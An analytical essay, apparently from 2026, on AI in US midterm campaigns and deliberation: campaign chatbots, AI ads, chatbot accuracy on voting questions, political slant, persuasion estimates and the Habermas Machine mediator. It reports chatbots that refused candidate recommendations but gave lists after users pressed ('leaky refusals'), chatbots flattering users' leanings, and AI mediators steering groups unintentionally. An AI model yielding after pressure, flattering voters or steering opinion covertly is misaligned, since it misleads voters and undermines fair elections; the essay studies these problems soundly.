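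Few voters respond to campaign chatbots. Tadepalli relates that one campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. Companies that sell the technology report higher response rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both could be true if each voter got several texts.

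CMOtech reports that nearly 71,000 texts sent with another company's system got a 2% response rate, with a peak of 4.77%. The company called that peak nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1%. Sellers have an incentive to publicise their best results, so a response rate of 1% to 2% seems the safest assumption.

Campaigns also value these conversations because they show what thousands of voters want. That knowledge could make a candidate more responsive, or could help a campaign privately tell each voter what they want to hear. Nathan Rifkin, whose company organises and raises money for progressive campaigns, fears that a chatbot will give false information or that someone will get it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. The companies that supply the technology say many campaigns that use it prefer not to disclose this, so nobody has a reliable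 count of them.

### Advertisements made with AI

Campaign spending on advertisements that used AI-generated pictures, video or voices was more than 3,000 times its 2024 level, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The multiple is so large mainly because the implied 2024 total was only about $60,000. All political advertising in the 2026 cycle cost more than $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI advertisements made up less than 3% of it.

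The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found the AI advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring. It had identified 33 by May and 164 by early September. At that point, Republican candidates and their allies accounted for 83% of the spending, and Democrats and their allies for 14%. By mid-October the total was 220 (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). The group says it must be missing some, because viewers often can't tell that an advertisement used AI.

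Most of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project found did not disclose their use of AI. In September, 69% carried no disclaimer, and these accounted for 78% of the spending (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). On average, about 1.6 times as much was spent on an advertisement without a disclaimer as on one with a disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers.

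A missing disclaimer matters more when a political advertisement uses a deepfake, which makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, than when it replaces a stock photograph with an AI-generated street scene. The street scene misleads nobody about a candidate. More than 30 states have laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, and *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) describes labels on deepfakes as the most common requirement.

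In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an advertisement that showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reading out posts from his X account. According to PolitiFact (2026), the posts were real but the footage was AI-generated. Viewers also judge politicians by their face and tone, so anyone who thought the footage was real would have judged Talarico partly on a performance he never gave. A label could help, since in earlier experiments people inferred less from AI-generated images when the images were labelled.

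### Changing what chatbots say about politicians

Campaigns and political influence operations now also write web pages to get their messages repeated in chatbots' answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's report for NPR. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center calls this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to the top of search results.

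The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools to measure which sources they cite. The test covered 63 close races and used questions that Google's autocomplete suggests. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that local and regional news supplied 17% of the 1.57 million citations, national news 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%. In October the chatbots cited social media much less often than before, and they cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined.

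So a campaign that states its positions clearly online has some chance of getting them into a chatbot's answer, and there is nothing wrong with that. But it might have more success if it published them on a site that looked like a local newspaper. Bot Mutiny has also reported that ChatGPT cited sites that posed as local news and promoted Democratic House candidates. A voter who asked ChatGPT about those candidates would get a party's message while believing that both the chatbot and the newspaper it cited were neutral. This is hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense, and the company that runs the chatbot may not know about it.

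Chatbots also cite different sources when asked about a candidate's alleged faults. When the testers' questions used opponents' attacks, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. Bot Mutiny describes this as a shift towards less trustworthy sources, which is only partly true, since local papers may cover such accusations better than an encyclopedia. All the attacks were on Democrats, so the test can't show whether chatbots treat attacks on the two parties alike.

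Yamil Velez, who ran the eight-week trial of hidden persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably help the more vocal candidates. He would prefer chatbots that draw on a curated database of verified information, which is roughly how BallotBot worked. But someone has to choose what goes into the database, and a challenger with no record and no press coverage might hardly appear in it.

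### How many voters asked

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures that McQue cites. That comes to about a fifth of adults, but the figures don't measure how many asked about the election. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) notes that pollsters rarely ask about political use, so the companies' own records are the best evidence.

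Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%.

The last figure is small partly because it is a share of all conversations with Claude, including those about homework and business plans. It amounts to about one in fifty conversations about elections, and it comes from an ordinary week in September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share was about ten times what it had been in that September week. Most people still wanted information,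 such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to want help deciding when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures.

Data from the spring primaries fit this pattern. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held congressional primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations that were political by about 20%. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Both sources cover one company's chatbot, and people who use other chatbots may ask for advice more often.

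Chatbots could change the most votes in the contests where people most want help. Voters know little about most judges. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, opinions on an unfamiliar ballot measure moved much further than opinions on Trump and Harris did. Local candidates also get less news coverage, so a chatbot has fewer sources to draw on, and a single planted website could have more influence on its answers.

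### How often the answers were wrong

In October, 13.9% of answers to questions about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, according to Gardner. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

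On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the testers had reached Claude partly through its API, the interface for programmers, where some safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. The website does have one safeguard, a banner that points visitors to the nonpartisan service TurboVote, where they could check a deadline, but the banner would not correct a wrong answer from Claude.

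The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Chatbots seem to answer election questions more accurately than in 2024, when testers rated about half of their answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model said that Californians could vote by text message. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different questions and standards. Velez said that AI tools were becoming more accurate, and that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an internet search instead. Search engines also make mistakes. In a test with false stories from foreign propaganda, chatbots debunked about three quarters of them, and an expert told Huo that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

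### Chatbots that recommend candidates

McQue also reported on an NPR test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates in New York's races for governor, attorney general, comptroller and the state legislature. NPR posed as a liberal voter concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. All five chatbots refused at first. NPR then told them the voter was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates. Only Gemini kept refusing, Bot Mutiny reports.

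Tim Chambers, who works for the firm that tested the chatbots' accuracy, said his team calls these "leaky refusals". OpenAI replied that the test was designed to get a particular response and wasn't typical of how voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts. Anthropic's defence is reasonable, because voting guides have long matched candidates to voters' stated views, and voters can check the match. It is less convincing when applied to the whole ballot. A comptroller mainly looks after the state's finances, so a voter's opinion on abortion is little help in judging who would do that job well.

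None of the chatbots recommended a candidate to the independent. That may be the right response to a voter whose only stated concern is the cost of living, which every candidate promises to reduce. But the chatbots gave lists only to the other two voters, who could probably have guessed the names from the party labels.

The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the Netherlands' parliamentary election in October 2025. It gave them profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties and asked which party each voter should choose. The first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Some other parties almost never came first, even for voters who shared their positions. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. *Chatbots show political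 bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports a similar tendency in ChatGPT and Gemini.

The American test could hardly have revealed this problem, because when there are two main parties, a chatbot told only that a voter is conservative will usually pick the candidate she would have picked herself. A chatbot choosing among fifteen parties has to distinguish between several on the same side, and the Dutch results suggest that chatbots often pick the best-known one. American voters face a similar choice in primaries and in nonpartisan races for judge, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates.

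### How an adviser steers without anyone intending it

Probably nobody at the companies wanted Dutch voters to choose Wilders, but a chatbot can acquire a political slant, a consistent lean towards one party or ideology, without anyone intending it. Its training text may discuss some parties more often or more favourably. In post-training, the people who rate its answers may prefer the answers they agree with. When it searches the web, its answers depend on whoever has published the most. A model that always began its answers about a rent cap with the tenants' case would also favour one side, even if every answer was accurate.

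Chatbots also tend to agree with the user. A voter who says she is leaning towards a candidate may get a warmer description of him than one who mentions doubts, and each may take the answer as an independent opinion. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that researchers at MIT are studying how answers differ between users. They said it was too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias, but that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

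A chatbot with a political slant pushes all its users the same way, so it can change who wins an election. One that tends to agree with its users reinforces what they already think. These effects may cancel out in the vote total, but they leave each user more certain than the evidence warrants. Agreement is also harder to detect than slant. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% and 96% for two Claude models, but a chatbot that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could do well on a test of whether it treats opposing views alike.

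Experiments suggest that slanted answers affect people's choices even when no one has told the model to persuade. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three ordinary language models for five exchanges. The models had no instructions to support either candidate, but they chose Biden in a simulated election. After the conversations, about 20% of Trump's supporters supported him less strongly, and Biden's lead among all participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Some of this change may have come from people answering a little differently the second time, since the study compared the same people before and after.

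In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral model to consult while they formed opinions on obscure policies and divided a city budget between four services. People given a slanted model moved towards its side, even when that side was opposed to their own party's. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less. The researchers slanted the models deliberately, and an accidental slant in a commercial chatbot would usually be weaker. The obscure policies were still a good choice, since those are the questions on which voters seem to want a chatbot's advice.

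Accounts of manipulation that require intention don't apply if nobody intended the slant. Tarsney's account does apply, provided the answers lead a voter away from what she would choose if well informed. The Dutch profiles come close to measuring this, because the testers knew which party each voter agreed with most.

### How far a texting campaign could move opinion

Persuasion by text fails at two stages before the argument even matters, because most people don't reply and most of those who do soon stop. Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of the average effect on everyone a campaign targets. If 1.7% reply, 15% of those stay engaged, and a long conversation moves them 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift is

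0.017 × 0.15 × 10 ≈ 0.026 points,

or about 0.03. The next table varies each input. The low value for the shift is the gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, and the high value is Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for the most persuasive chatbot they could design.

| Case | Reply | Stay engaged | Shift in those who stay (points) | Average shift among all targeted (points) |
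|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.7% | 15% | 10 | 0.026 |
| Fewer replies | 1% | 15% | 10 | 0.015 |
| Highest reply rate a seller has claimed | 10% | 15% | 10 | 0.15 |
| Fewer stay | 1.7% | 10% | 10 | 0.017 |
| More stay | 1.7% | 20% | 10 | 0.034 |
| Well-known candidates | 1.7% | 15% | 2.9 | 0.007 |
| Most persuasive chatbot | 1.7% | 15% | 15.9 | 0.041 |
| Every input low | 1% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.003 |
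| Every input high | 10% | 20% | 15.9 | 0.32 |

The reply rate matters most because it is the input that could plausibly change by a factor of six. Doubling the number of people who reply adds more than making the chatbot as persuasive as possible.

The starting case may be too low because it counts only people who stayed for an hour or more, whereas the experimental conversations lasted about seven to fourteen minutes. If half of those who replied had a conversation that long, the average shift would be 0.085 points. But people text slowly, with long gaps, so an hour of texting may contain no more argument than ten minutes of chat. Those who reply may also be the campaign's strongest supporters and opponents, whose votes are the least likely to change.

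Moving someone on an opinion scale doesn't necessarily change their vote. Of a million targeted voters, 17,000 would reply in the starting case and 2,550 would stay in the conversation. The pro-Harris chatbot raised intended votes for Harris by 2.1 percentage points. The same effect among those 2,550 people would add about 54 votes. On an obscure ballot measure, perhaps one in ten would change their vote, or 255 people. Either number could decide a very close local race, though some of the effect would fade before Election Day.

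When voters choose to consult a chatbot, it doesn't have to get strangers to reply. Suppose one voter in ten asks the same chatbot about a race and its slant moves them 3 points. The average shift across all voters would be 0.3 points, more than ten times the shift in the starting case, all in one direction. Nobody has measured either number in a real election, but neither seems absurd for a popular chatbot and an unfamiliar contest.

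Chatbthe errors about voting procedures could matter as much as persuasion. If one voter in ten asks a chatbot how to cast a ballot, 5.9% of them get an answer that could mislead them, and a tenth of those act on it, about 590 voters in a million lose their vote. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and many people will have voted before and know the rules. Still, a developer that wants to protect elections may do more good by getting registration deadlines right than by making its chatbot's arguments less persuasive.

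### The dispute over the real-world record

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments doesn't carry over to real politics. He points to the low reply rates and to campaigns admitting that their AI advertisements weren't very effective. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such operations spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

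The reply rate is the strongest of these points because it directly measures how few people a campaign reaches. The record of foreign operations is weaker evidence because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and it may be more likely to miss the ones that look like ordinary users. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has ever seen an anonymous account change someone's mind with an AI-written line. Probably few people have, but if a hidden AI did change someone's mind, it would look as though a person had done it.

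His most ambitious argument is that if the AI advertising had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they paid for about 90% of it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument can't isolate the effect of AI. Polls can easily be wrong by several points when pollsters misjudge who will vote, and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be too small to detect against such an error. Perhaps Republicans would have done slightly worse without the advertisements. Polls also include the effect of anything voters saw before they answered, and the Wesleyan Media Project had already counted $137 million of the $187 million by mid-October. The final polls could therefore have missed only the effect of the last few weeks' advertising.

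Republicans also led in advertising of every kind. Between 28 September and 11 October, advertisers spent $267 million for Republicans in Senate races and $196 million for Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). By Tadepalli's reasoning, the result would count against conventional advertising too. The experiments also didn't test advertisements with AI-generated pictures. Such advertisements can't answer a viewer's objections or supply 37 claims in 14 minutes, so their failure would be weak evidence about chatbots that can.

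Tadepalli's argument makes a large effect less likely. If AI advertising had moved voters by five points, something else would have had to move them much further the other way, and nobody has suggested what. The argument doesn't rule out an effect of half a point, which could still decide the closest races.

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but expects several bottlenecks to limit its influence. One is getting people's attention, and he thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder. If he is right, the experiments measure a real effect that campaigns can't yet use much. Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and reshaping what a whole society takes for granted. By that standard, a system that wins a 14-minute debate but can't get a stranger to answer a text is not yet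 as good as a professional. The two describe much the same facts and disagree mainly about whether attracting an audience is part of persuasion or comes before it.

If getting people's attention is a separate obstacle from persuading them, AI's influence could grow quickly wherever people already give it their attention, even if its arguments don't improve. The tenfold rise in election conversations on Claude is an early sign that voters will give chatbots their attention. But most of those voters asked for facts, such as registration deadlines, which gives a chatbot little opportunity to change their politics. The real-world record that Tadepalli describes comes almost entirely from campaigns and propagandists, so it provides very little evidence about the influence of chatbots that voters consult themselves.

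Campaigns could settle part of the dispute with an experiment that randomly assigns voters who reply to a text to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that only explains how to vote. Among people who reply, the expected shift is 15% of 10 points, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 30, an 80% chance of detecting that shift requires about 6,300 people in each group. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text about 740,000 voters, and more if some of those who replied ignored the survey afterwards. Vector Political alone had sent 2.5 million texts by July. Comparing a random group of voters who were texted with another who were not would fail, because the average shift would be 0.026 points and detecting it with the same probability would take more than 20 million people in each group.

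## An AI mediator that drafts group statements

An AI mediator works for a whole group, unlike campaign chatbots and voters' assistants, which talk with one person at a time. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in 2023 in experiments with 5,734 British residents. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and were less divided after using it. Critics reply that an AI can bring a group to agreement without the group reasoning its way there.

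### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose five residents of Ana's city use the machine to discuss the rent cap. It takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model takes the five paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second, much smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the 16, based on what that resident wrote.
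4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs steps 2 to 4 four times, so the residents get four statements to choose from.
5. The residents rank the four themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each resident privately criticises it. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, the residents rank those, and they finally choose between the old winner and the new one.

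Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings. The second model predicts how much a person will agree with a statement based on what they already think, unlike the model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick persuasive replies.

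*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the predicted vote in steps 3 and 4 did more than any other part of the system to make the statements popular. But a resident can also lose influence at this stage without knowing it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. If the model misreads Ana's paragraph, the vote it predicts for her will be wrong, and she never sees it. The follow-up warns that this may happen more to people who write non-standard English, and suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

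The machine is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that democracy depends on people reaching a shared understanding through rational argument. In his ideal discussion, everyone may speak, any claim is open to challenge, and only the better argument decides the outcome. Tessler and colleagues borrowed his idea that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Their procedure gives everyone a say and a chance to object, and nobody can shout anyone else down. But it selects statements by how many people will like them and does not check whether the winning statement contains the better argument.

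### How the voting rule picks a winner

The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates in pairs. Suppose seven residents have three statements about the rent cap to choose from:

- Three residents rank A over B over C.
- Two rank B over C over A.
- Two rank C over A over B.

Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Each statement therefore loses to one of the others in a majority vote.

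The Schulze method gets out of the circle by also counting indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a path from A to C. A path is only as strong as its weakest link, meaning the smallest majority along it. For each pair of statements, the method finds the strongest path in each direction:

| From | To | Strongest path | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A → B | 5 |
| B | A | B → C → A | 4, the smaller of 5 and 4 |
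| A | C | A → B → C | 5, the smaller of 5 and 5 |
| C | A | C → A | 4 |
| B | C | B → C | 5 |
| C | B | C → A → B | 4, the smaller of 4 and 5 |

A's paths to B and C are each stronger than the paths back, by 5 to 4, so A wins. In effect, the method discards the narrowest of the three majorities, the 4–3 vote for C over A.

Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because near-identical candidates don't split the vote under it, which matters when a language model may draft the same compromise several times. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that it lets a bare majority override everyone else. If four residents rank A over B over C, and the other three rank B over C over A, then A wins because four people prefer it to either rival, but it would be odd to call A common ground when the other three like it least.

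They would instead use a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, the proportional veto core. Under it, a group of voters can block a statement if they all prefer enough of the alternatives to it, and larger groups need fewer alternatives. The three dissenters are 43% of the residents, so they can block any statement to which they all prefer more than 57% of the alternatives. They prefer two of the three statements, or 67%, to A, so they can block it. The other four can't block B, because they prefer only one of the three statements, or 33%, to it and would need more than 43%. C fails because everyone prefers B. That leaves B, which is everybody's first or second choice. In the earlier example, A would have passed this test.

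### Results with British participants

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, each with a randomly chosen member as its mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the machine's lead over a professional could be smaller or nonexistent.

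Participants preferred the statement revised using their criticisms over the original about two thirds of the time. They might have liked it better just because it came later and they had put effort into it, so the researchers showed another 245 people a mix of statements, some from a version of the machine that had been given their criticisms and some from one that hadn't. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

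Opinions also converged. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, so a five-person group split four to one scores 60 points. Across three experiments with 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight points on average. Moving one person from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points in a group of five, so the gain amounts to one person changing sides in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

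Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. This is the main evidence that the AI mediator did more than show people what others thought. However, the researchers recruited this group separately and left out the criticism stage. Human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence in the rounds they won, so the cause may be mediation itself rather than anything specific to AI.

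The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then used these lists to estimate how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statement, rising to 36% in the one written after the criticisms. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

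Finally, the researchers tried the machine on 200 people who were representative of the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, found the participants. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike members of a real assembly, they didn't hear from experts. Agreement within groups rose again, and on some questions separate groups moved in the same direction. The share who thought Britain should try to reduce its prison population went from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter went from 39% to 51%. There were weaker shifts in favour of encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, and no shift on Brexit.

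### Newer versions

Chinchilla is very old by 2026 standards, but a newer model would not necessarily do better. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that their system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model, probably because they had trained theirs on people's rankings and had only given Gemini instructions.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the machine built on Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It scored 15.54 with one candidate statement and 15.55 with fifty, where lower is better, so having more candidates brought no clear improvement. With one candidate there is nothing to vote on, so the predicted election seems to have added nothing here. That conflicts with the original finding, but language models scored the statements instead of participants. The election may also work only if the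 model predicts votes well. Repeating the whole procedure with new groups of people and a current model would be much more informative.

Later work has tried to make the machine work for more people. The experiments used groups of up to five, and a statement that has to please thousands could easily be too vague to mean anything. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, combine these ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check at each level whether the statement still reflected their view. Participants still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This saves effort, but the opinions that converge may be mostly the representatives' rather than the participants'.

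### Common ground or steering

Suppose the five residents start out split three to two over the rent cap and end up four to one in favour of a statement recommending a two-year trial. They may have discovered that a trial meets most of their concerns. Or the first drafts may have happened to recommend a trial, and the residents may have gone along with a fluent text that mentioned everyone's worries.

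Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that the designers built the system to produce agreement and then counted agreement as success. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants had no control over the agenda. A language model wrote the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. The drafting can also introduce a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that several families of language models add a consistent lean when they draft or improve texts on contested topics.

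Tessler and colleagues have a fairly good reply. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, could criticise them, and had the final vote. The more someone agreed with the final statement, the more their opinion moved towards the other members' initial views, as one would expect if they had found common ground. A group statement can also describe a disagreement in a way that everyone accepts as fair, so people can endorse it without giving in.

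The researchers also tested for steering directly, by checking whether groups in the citizens' assembly moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model didn't explain the shifts, but the test is too weak to support that conclusion. The estimate was 0.11, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.25. Taken at face value, the estimate means that groups whose statements all leaned towards "agree" moved about 11 percentage points further in that direction than groups whose statements never did. The true figure could be as high as 25 points, which is more than the 15-point shift on prisons. The assembly also had no control group, unlike *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how conversations with AI change people's views.

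An experiment with a different kind of mediator did find that the AI steered groups. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 675 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide real donations between charities. Each group held one five-minute discussion without AI, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that stepped in with questions when, for example, people agreed too quickly. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, which was already high. But people gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less when the summarising AI was present and 5.5 points less with the questioning one. Nobody had told either AI to disfavour that charity. Judging from the transcripts, the AI seems to have repeated splits that one member had suggested, which the others then took as their starting point.

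Most participants still preferred having the AI there. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, though members' shares of the conversation were as unequal as before. So an AI may have steered a group even if the members approve of it, feel heard and agree with one another. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), which put AI agents into groups as ordinary members, warns that a consensus they have influenced may look from the outside like any other.

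Better evidence would come from experiments where the two explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | If people found common ground | If the draft steered them |
|---|---|---|
| Give similar groups drafts that lean opposite ways but have equal predicted approval, at random | Groups end up in about the same place | Groups end up where their draft leaned |
| Have some groups talk it over without AI | They reach similar positions | They settle somewhere else |
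| Use models from several developers | Results are similar | Results depend on the model |
| Ask participants a month later for the other side's reasons | They can give them | They remember only the statement |

The first is the most informative because only the draft differs. If 60% supported the rent cap after a draft that leaned in favour and 50% did after one that leaned against, the wording would account for the ten-point difference. It would also take little extra work, since the machine already produces 16 candidates and discards most of them. Similar results from several models would be weaker evidence, because the models may share a slant.

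The experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) included groups that talked without AI, though its AI didn't draft statements. In groups of three, 1,173 Americans discussed one of three policies. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and what opponents might think, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. Opinions moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions, but the people who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, before the discussion. This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot didn't lead them to opinions they wouldn't have reached anyway.

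The groups that had only watched a video converged too. The distance between their most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the chatbot groups. Ordinary conversation can evidently bring people closer together, at least when they are strangers who have agreed to take part. In the British study, the participants whose views didn't converge had read each other's opinions without discussing them. That comparison therefore shows that the AI mediator works better than reading other people's opinions, but not whether it works better than discussion.

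An AI mediator could mislead a group even without steering anyone, because it doesn't check facts. If three of the five residents repeat an invented statistic about evictions, a statement that includes it may well win. Choosing statements by predicted approval is also close to manipulation on Klenk's account, because the selection method doesn't assess whether the reasons are good. The residents can still reject a bad reason when they criticise the draft.

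### Participants who never talk to each other

The residents in this procedure communicate only with the AI, not with each other, much as the two sides in a labour dispute may sit in separate rooms while a mediator walks between them. According to Tessler and colleagues, this prevents anyone from dominating the discussion and may make people more honest, since no one is there to disapprove.

Palomo Hernández argues that the mediator leaves out most of what makes deliberation democratic, because it reduces citizens to supplying opinions and rating the results. This objection is especially strong against a machine named after Habermas, who thought people reach understanding by answering one another. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe points out that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.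 In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

How much this matters depends on the group's purpose. If a city council wants to know which version of a rent cap most people could live with, a well-drafted statement may be enough. But tenants and landlords who have to go on living in the same buildings also need some trust in each other, and reading a statement together is unlikely to create much of it. Tessler and colleagues concede in their follow-up that without that trust, a policy people support in principle can fail in practice. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

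AI can help a political conversation without taking it over. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), people argued online with a political opponent, and an AI suggested rewordings to one person in each pair, who could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak up in public, though neither changed position on the policy.

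The chatbot that Li and colleagues tested also left the discussion to people. Groups that had used it scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video on an index of discussion quality, which included giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. A language model did the scoring, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot said they understood the other side's reasons better than the other participants did. That difference had faded by the end, perhaps because everyone had heard those reasons from someone who held them.

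## Whether citizens can trust AI in public deliberation

Whether citizens trust AI in public deliberation is a separate question from whether they should. A group can be happy with an AI mediator that has distorted its views, and people can refuse to join a fair discussion because an AI runs it.

### Who would take part

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans about online discussions of public questions. Each person read six short descriptions of jobs that these discussions need, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions or flagging disruptive behaviour. In three of the descriptions, picked at random, an AI did the job, and in the other three humans did. After each one, people said how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be, for instance whether it would be fair.

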